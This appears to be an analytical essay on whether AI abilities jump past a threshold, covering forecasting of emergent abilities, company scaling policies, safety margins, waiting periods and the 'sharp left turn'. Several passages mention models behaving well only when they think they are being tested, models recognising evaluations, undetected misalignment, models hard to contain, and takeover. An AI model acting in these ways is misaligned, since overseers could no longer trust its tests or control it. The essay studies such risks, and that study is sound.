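Overall progress so far gives little support to the idea that testers would get no second chance. Even the jump from reasoning models in late 2024 happened in at least two stages, and outsiders could test the models after each one. Ruthenis can reply that this jump was not the threshold, and that the real transition might take only a few steps of a training run.

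### No agreed alarm

Even obvious signs may not lead people to act. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) starts with a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke began to fill a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students responded 75 percent of the time when alone, but only 10 percent of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody responded, even when the smoke made them cough. If each student had acted independently at the solo rate, at least one would have responded in about 98 percent of groups.

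Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look foolish, so each person stays calm and watches the others, who are doing the same. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels embarrassed to leave. He predicts that nothing short of AGI will have this effect for AI. Skeptics can always answer that a milestone was easier than people thought, as many concluded about chess after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997.

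Experts may not give much warning either. In 1901, two years before he helped build the first airplane, Wilbur Wright said that powered flight was 50 years away. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one. At a conference, Yudkowsky once asked a panel of leading AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing that AI would certainly not do within two years. Only two replied. One chose Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best score at the time was between 50 and 60 percent, and the panelist was confident it would not reach 80 or 90. A paper that appeared within weeks of the conference reported a score of 70 percent.

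Yudkowsky picked these cases because the experts were wrong or nearly wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often experts are wrong. But they do show that "I don't see how to do it" is weak evidence that something is far away. A recent example is the forecasters who thought a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still years away.

One commenter on the essay replied that people obey fire alarms because they have practiced since childhood. If so, a somewhat arbitrary sign might work for AI, provided people agreed on it in advance and rehearsed what to do. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni has proposed such signs, which he calls canaries. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that canaries help only if they appear well before AGI arrives.

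Yudkowsky expected that shortly before AGI, skeptics would still be pointing out that no AI could write computer science papers or hold a sensible conversation. AI systems now do both, but informed people still disagree about how close AGI is, as he predicted. We would also expect lasting disagreement if intelligence were a continuum, so the disagreement doesn't favor a threshold.

### Asking a model to reinvent a field

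The most direct reply to Ruthenis is to remove a field from a model's training data and ask the model to reinvent it. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes removing a known result along with everything that would give it away, such as supporting lemmas, paraphrases and chains of facts that imply it. The model would then have to derive it again from permitted axioms and tools. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar test for transformative breakthroughs such as relativity and evolution.

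The closest thing to a result is in Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), *Introducing talkie*. They trained a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, before digital computers existed. They then showed this model and smaller ones a few Python functions and gave them 100 attempts at each problem to write a new one. The only correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one case, the examples included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Scores rose slowly but steadily with scale.

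Success and failure are both hard to interpret. Models trained on old texts transcribed by ordinary scanning software learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, so a failure may be due to bad data. A success may be due to later text that leaked into the training data. Despite filtering, the model knew about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the United Nations. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a check for such leaks using 2,344 dated events from 1700 to 2025. If a model recalls an event from after its cutoff date, later text has probably leaked in. Leaked ideas are harder to check for because they may appear under other names or only as hints.

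Removing one modern topic from otherwise current data raises a similar problem. In *The Value of Not Knowing*, D'Ambrosio, Albalak and colleagues (2026) made models ignorant of dental hygiene, vaccination or one of two methods for developing neural networks. It is hard to decide what to remove. If the filter removes every mention of fluoride, the model can't rediscover its use in dentistry, but some mentions would give the answer away. When asked to solve problems in the missing topic, these models produced more novel and useful ideas than ordinary models of the same size. This is evidence about creativity, but the researchers didn't test whether the models could reinvent what people already knew.

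Even very small models can partly reconstruct something they have never seen. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained chess models on games without any checks. When the models were then shown the first check of a new game, their top choice among the legal replies was the move actually played in 65 to 68 percent of games, compared with 68 to 71 percent for models trained normally. These models had at most 163 million parameters, and nobody would call them generally intelligent. So reinventing a field is impressive only if the field is very different from everything left in the training data, and nobody has a good way to measure that difference.

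### Watching for new designs

The commenter who suggested removing a field also suggested watching for dangerous changes in architecture, especially any that let a model reprogram itself while in use. Ruthenis agreed that this would be useful because he expects AGI to need some such ability. The commenter could imagine an existing type of model gaining it by writing text that worked like a program to control its next steps, but thought this was exotic.

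Reasoning models arguably do a mild version of this, because the text they write steers what they do next. But they are still transformers, so someone watching only for new architectures would have missed the clearest jump in overall ability so far.

### Forecasting an ability before it appears

If abilities depend on gradual changes, researchers should be able to predict them from smaller models. Training loss is a partial guide, but models that differ only in their random seed can learn the same skill at quite different times.

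In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on the task being tested. The ability then appeared in weaker models than usual, and with more examples, even weaker models succeeded. The researchers extended this trend back toward zero examples to estimate when the ability would appear without extra training. In some cases, they could correctly predict whether it would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation, which is one model ahead for a developer who quadruples computation each time.

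Marosi and Antal made more precise forecasts of a narrower kind. They removed some or all of the training signal for one skill, such as replying to check, and measured how far the skill fell behind in small models. They then used the result to predict the delay in other models. They give the errors in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds, and the last column converts these into percentage points for a model that scores 50 percent:

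| What they predicted | Typical error (logits) | Error at a score of 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Chess models left out of the calibration | 0.026–0.040 | About 1 point |
| Capitals of countries, in models with 7 billion parameters | 0.14 | 3 points |
| Five skills in other subjects, with nothing fitted to them | 0.26–0.80 | 6–19 points |
| One skill in matching brackets, with nothing fitted to it | 1.7 | 35 points |

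The method was therefore very accurate for skills it had been adjusted to, but it could be badly wrong about others. It also predicts only how far other models will lag behind a larger model that received all the training data for the skill, so it cannot be used for a dangerous ability that no model has yet shown.

### Abilities that tests miss

A model can also be very close to acquiring an ability while its test score is near zero. Marosi and Antal trained a model on molecules written as text but withheld the training signal for the digits that close a ring of atoms. Where a ring should have closed, the model gave the right digit a probability of 0.0004. Two training steps after they restored the signal, the probability was 0.36. Anyone who tested the model just before those two steps would have reported that it could not do the task.

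The researchers found a better indicator than the score. For each model that lacked the data for a skill, they measured how far above the target level a second model was that had the data and matched the first in size and general progress. In chess, when the second model was exactly at the target, the first needed 30 percent of the data required to learn from scratch. Each logit above the target reduced this about 13-fold, to roughly 2 percent at one logit and 0.2 percent at two. Among 207 training runs that started with scores near the floor, this measure correctly ranked 85 percent of pairs by how much data they needed. The score correctly ranked 53 percent, barely better than chance.

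The saving in data was specific to the withheld skill. When the researchers taught the chess models a scrambled version of the rule, which was just as hard to learn from scratch, the models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data as they did for the real rule. So the models already had much of what they needed for the real rule, and were not simply fast learners in general.

The same problem affects tests of frontier models, since their scores depend on the software and instructions that testers use. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did much better on unfamiliar games when the software preserved its reasoning between requests. A high score is good evidence that a model has an ability, but a low one is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. Developers can measure dangerous abilities more accurately by fine-tuning a copy of each new model on a dangerous task before release. This is often cheaper than training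 a comparison model, but it teaches the copy to do the task.

By measuring a network's internals, researchers could in principle detect an ability that no test reveals. Ruthenis suggests checking for the mechanism for general intelligence throughout training, stopping as soon as it forms, and experimenting on the resulting weak system. But the researchers who tracked grokking through a network's internals had to study the finished network before they knew what to measure. Nobody has identified a fully formed mechanism for general intelligence in a machine or a brain.

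### What people did about the warnings of 2026

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. On November 24, the Axios article *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that many employees no longer believed the two companies could safely release their strongest internal models. According to Axios, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests.

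The low-threshold and continuum views predict incidents like these before any catastrophe. The incidents did not produce agreement, as some insiders thought the problem was fixable and others said training should stop. But the July letter may have partly served as a fire alarm, because employees who were privately worried could now see that more than a thousand others were too.

Company leaders then spoke more openly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. On November 30, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

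The delay was a real but small change in conduct. In December, the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, so it is not a clear case of a company responding to a particular warning. The US government was less receptive. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's proposals for legislation "regulatory capture".

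Yudkowsky predicted something like this in 2017, arguing that institutions that have ignored an obvious problem will not suddenly become competent when the next sign appears. The companies did better than that, since they acknowledged the danger and accepted a few days' delay. But that is a very short delay if employees are right that their companies can't safely release the models they already have.

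Gradual progress gives people more chances to act, but it can also make waiting easier. Suppose each new model is 10 percent more dangerous than the last, and people react only when a model is at least 20 percent more dangerous than the one before. After ten models the danger has grown 2.6-fold, and nobody has reacted. Yudkowsky saw a similar habit among donors to his research institute, where people who planned to give "next year" quite often had the same plan a year later.

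## Can safety measures that tighten in stages keep up?

The leading AI developers plan to add safeguards in stages. They test each new model for dangerous abilities and compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability that they have said in advance will trigger stronger safeguards. If a model reaches the threshold, they have to add those safeguards before going further. For example, a developer might decide that once a model can give a novice real help with a biological weapon, it will block such requests and protect the model's weights against skilled thieves. This lets developers avoid the burden of strong safeguards while models are weak, but it works only if tests reveal a dangerous ability before it can do harm.

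### The rules in late 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy matched levels of ability with required safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. A rewrite in February 2026 weakened that promise by making it depend partly on what competitors do. Under the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports on its models, and outsiders review some of these reports. It separately lists the measures it recommends for the whole industry.

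Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for abilities related to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. An ability is "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. A model with High ability needs safeguards before release, and one with Critical ability also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, revised in September 2025, similarly defines "critical capability levels" for misuse, for automated AI research, and for models that might undermine human control.

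The European Union's AI Act bases its threshold on training computation instead of ability. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, about four times the number used to train PaLM. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

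The three companies' first frameworks gave numbers for how often to test. OpenAI planned to test at every doubling of effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. The later versions are less specific:

| Rules | When developers test | Margin below the dangerous level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Every fourfold increase in effective computing power, and every three months | Sixfold in effective computing power |
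| Anthropic, 2026 | A Risk Report every three to six months, with updates for some individual models | No fixed number |
| OpenAI, 2025 | For each new frontier model or major upgrade | No fixed number |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Regularly, at no fixed interval | Tests should raise an alert before a model reaches the level, but there is no fixed number |
| EU AI Act | Once training passes 10<sup>25</sup> operations | None in terms of ability |

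Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold margin, and that its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence, according to its published version history (Anthropic, 2026). The company thought the risk was minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. Better tests are worth having, but a longer interval uses up more of the margin.

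### How long a margin lasts

The company frameworks assume that a model's ability will not go from safe to dangerous between one test and the next. (The EU rule assumes instead that danger roughly follows the amount of computation.) Suppose that ability doubles every *d* days and that the threshold is *m* doublings below the dangerous level. If a model passes the threshold just after a test, nobody will notice until the next one, *T* days later. Safeguards then take another *S* days. A sudden one-off gain worth *j* doublings uses up part of the margin, so the safeguards are ready in time only if

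$$T + S < (m - j)\,d$$

METR's time horizon has been doubling about every 131 days, so a margin of two doublings lasts about 262 days. This is how many of those days remain for building safeguards:

| | Length of the margin | Left if tests are 90 days apart | Left if tests are 180 days apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 262 days | 172 days | 82 days |
| One-off gain worth one doubling | 131 days | 41 days | −49 days |
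| One-off gain worth two doublings | 0 days | −90 days | −180 days |

A negative number means the model becomes dangerous that many days before the next test. Faster growth has a similar effect. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues note in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate. If the growth of time horizons sped up by the same factors, a margin of two doublings would last 202 days at 1.3 times and 87 days at 3 times.

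These figures are only illustrative, because a model with twice the time horizon is not necessarily twice as dangerous. But jumps of this size do happen. Reasoning models produced about two years' progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index in half a year. At that rate, a safety margin meant to last a year would have run out in about three months, before a developer who tested every six months had run the next test.

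Developers can avoid this problem by testing every new model before anyone uses it, because a jump of any size will then appear in the test results. But a jump still leaves no time to prepare, so the developer has to hold the model back until the safeguards are ready. Anthropic's original promise to pause was therefore essential to the scheme, especially if abilities jump.

### Thresholds in practice

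OpenAI faced a case like this in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how a few days of tests on Astra, an unreleased model, led the company to conclude that it could not rule out Critical ability in cyberattacks. The tests allowed OpenAI to find the problem and announce it before release. But when the framework came out in 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that it did not yet specify what the company would have to do if a model reached Critical. A company that leaves this open may have to design its response under pressure to release the model.

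Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has been harder to apply. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but acknowledged that a crossing was becoming difficult to rule out and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. The threshold referred to fitting two years of progress into one, which could mean that AI doubled the rate of overall progress or only that it doubled researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic had to clarify that it meant overall progress. By Cotra's reasoning, that requires far more than doubling researchers' productivity, so the choice of meaning could move the threshold by several generations of models.

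METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed their early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by late November Anthropic had said it met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. If METR's suspicion is right, Anthropic took months to recognize that a threshold had been crossed, and a margin of two doublings would have shrunk considerably in that time. Gradual progress makes this problem worse because there is no obvious moment when a model crosses a threshold.

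### A wait between models

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed a measure that depends less on such judgments. He outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve AI, and government power over the pace of development. The limit on AI improving AI would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which developers could not use a much stronger new model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the waiting period.

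Amodei describes AI's role in improving AI as "a broad spectrum of activities". At one end, companies have used models for years to write code that filters data. At the other, a model would build its successor without humans helping or understanding how, and the successor would do the same. The waiting period lets people draw a line on that spectrum without finding a natural boundary.

At one doubling every 131 days, ability grows by a factor of about 1.4 in 60 days and 1.6 in 90 days, so a wait of 60 to 90 days gives testers as much time as that growth would take. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, but ability grows by only about 8 percent in that time. Neither version would keep ability below a chosen level if a new model doubled it at once. But the wait starts only once the new model exists, so testers get the same number of days however large the jump was.

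The wait also sets developers back more when the new model is much better than the old one. Suppose a new model would make research 10 percent faster. If researchers have to use the old model for 60 days, they fall behind by six days' work at the old speed, which takes about five and a half days to make up with the new model. If the new model would double their speed, the same wait sets them back 30 days. This is useful because the largest jumps most need careful testing.

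A wait before internal deployment that applies only to "much stronger" models could encourage developers to advance in small steps. For example, if the rule covers any model at least 20 percent better than the one before, a series of 10 percent improvements would never trigger it. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes comparing each version with the last model that completed its wait. The second small step would then trigger the rule, since two gains of 10 percent make 21 percent. The wait would start when the developer files a digital fingerprint of the model's weights with an auditor. It would last ten days at first and perhaps rise to 90, because some problems with stronger models, such as those involving memory or large groups of AI agents, take longer to find.

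### How much time the proposals would buy

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much several of these measures would delay later milestones. The estimates in the first three rows come from Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and the last comes from Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*:

| Measure | Expected delay |
|---|---|
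| Anthropic's six-week delay in training one model | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated, and 4 weeks until nearly all white-collar work is |
| A 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months until the same milestones |
| A 15 percent cap on computing power for research into new capabilities | About a year until rapid AI self-improvement |

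The six-week delay has so little effect because only the main training run stops. Researchers can keep improving their methods, which will benefit the next AI system. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay's effect. Amodei called the delay very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since Anthropic may lose a good part of its lead without much change in when dangerous AI arrives.

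Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is longer than the wait because the setbacks add up over successive models, but still short because research continues with the best model that has finished its wait. In September, Amodei hoped that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two". These estimates agree closely but are not independent, and they all assume that AI will soon do most of the work of improving itself. If that assumption is wrong, the waits would delay progress less, but they would also be less necessary.

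Outsiders cannot easily tell how much a voluntary delay slows a company down. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of training and would use its computers for the next stage of work on those models. Constantin reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, which suggests a larger change than that. Larsen and Dean propose that companies regularly disclose what they use their computing power for and let an independent auditor check the figures, which would answer the commenter's question.

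### Do safety methods stop working?

All these measures assume that developers can make the next model safe if they have enough time. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, questioned this in a 2022 essay about what he called the "sharp left turn". He argued that at some point an AI's abilities will work well across many new fields, but the training that made it behave well will not carry over. Ruthenis expects much the same when a general mechanism becomes dominant.

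Soares thinks abilities generalize better than good values because mistaken beliefs lead to failures that expose them. An engineer with a false theory of bridges will see a bridge fall, but one with a correct theory and bad goals will build a bridge that serves those goals. He compares this to evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes. Their descendants became clever enough to invent contraception and kept wanting sex, although it no longer reliably led to children.

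This requires only that ability spreads to new situations faster than good behavior does, so it could happen gradually, even if general intelligence has no sharp threshold. A sudden change would be more dangerous, because developers would have less chance to notice the gap and correct it.

People who expect gradual progress usually reply that stronger systems will have more serious versions of problems researchers can already study, such as a model that behaves well only when it thinks someone is testing it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, as a limitation of its risk assessment, the possibility that the company's models recognize tests more often than it believes. If developers learn to detect this in today's models, some of what they learn should apply to later ones. The reply is less convincing for a system that can defeat all the methods they have practiced with, because even a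 familiar problem might then need an entirely new solution.

Anthropic also relies on continuity in its own safety case. The report argues that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment, in which a model has harmful goals nobody has noticed, is very unlikely in the models it covers. One of its four supporting arguments is that experience with earlier models makes this unlikely. If general intelligence is a sharp threshold, that experience would be weak evidence about a model that had crossed it, and Anthropic would have to rely on the other three arguments, such as its direct assessment of the new model. The report lists sudden changes with scale among its limitations.

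Experiments in 2026 suggest that good behavior can carry over to new situations but often doesn't. In *Teaching Claude Why*, published in May, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma. Training on stories of AIs behaving well and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved scores on that test but not results on separate audits.

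This resembles the difference between a transformer that learns a procedure and one that learns a shortcut. Training on the test cases seems to have taught the models what to do in those cases, while the other training taught something broader. In December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team was less encouraging about alignment training overall, saying that it "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

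These findings count against the strongest version of Soares's claim, that good behavior cannot generalize far, but they do not settle whether it will keep up as models become more capable. Kutasov and colleagues changed the situation while the model's abilities stayed much the same, but a sharp left turn would change the abilities too. A closer test would apply the same safety training to increasingly capable models and check whether its effects extend to each model's new skills.

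### Choosing measures without knowing which view is right

Some measures make sense whether or not general intelligence has a threshold. Protecting a model's weights from theft is useful if danger arrives suddenly, because there may be no time to do it later. It is also useful if danger grows slowly, because each model will be more valuable to thieves than the last. Testing every model before its developer uses it internally makes sense in both cases, as does giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. Waiting periods do too, if the model can be contained while people test it.

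Limits on computing power for research do not depend on anyone's ability to recognize a dangerous model. Lifland prefers them to rules that block a model at a capability threshold, because the science of risk assessment is too weak to avoid disputed judgments. Larsen and Dean expect that a year's delay would probably not prevent an AI takeover, so they would use the year to set up something more durable. Anthropic may also be moving toward rules on pace. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company's October roadmap treats the speed of research and the release of dangerous models as separate problems.

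Other measures are reliable only if progress is smooth, including long intervals between tests, fixed margins in computing power, and safety cases based on experience with earlier models. The EU's threshold also depends on smooth progress, because a better training method can make a model much more capable without using more computation.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a limit based partly on perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. If a model were always choosing among ten equally likely tokens, its perplexity would be 10. Companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports this as one measure among several but warns that companies could evade it. For example,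 a very capable model that never used the letter Z would have high perplexity on ordinary text. Pachocki acknowledges that the limit would miss improvements made after the initial training, such as those that produced reasoning models.

The threshold view would justify more drastic steps. If safety methods tested on weaker systems will fail on a general intelligence, developers should stop before they create one, even if every test looks reassuring. They should also put much more effort into looking for a general mechanism inside networks, which would be a poor use of money if no such mechanism exists.

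One can support a pause without believing in a sharp threshold. Lifland recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible and seeking an international agreement, because making superintelligent AI safe could take many years even without a sudden change in how it works. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He estimates that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the safety work takes many years, that lead is far too short for the United States to slow down alone without being overtaken.
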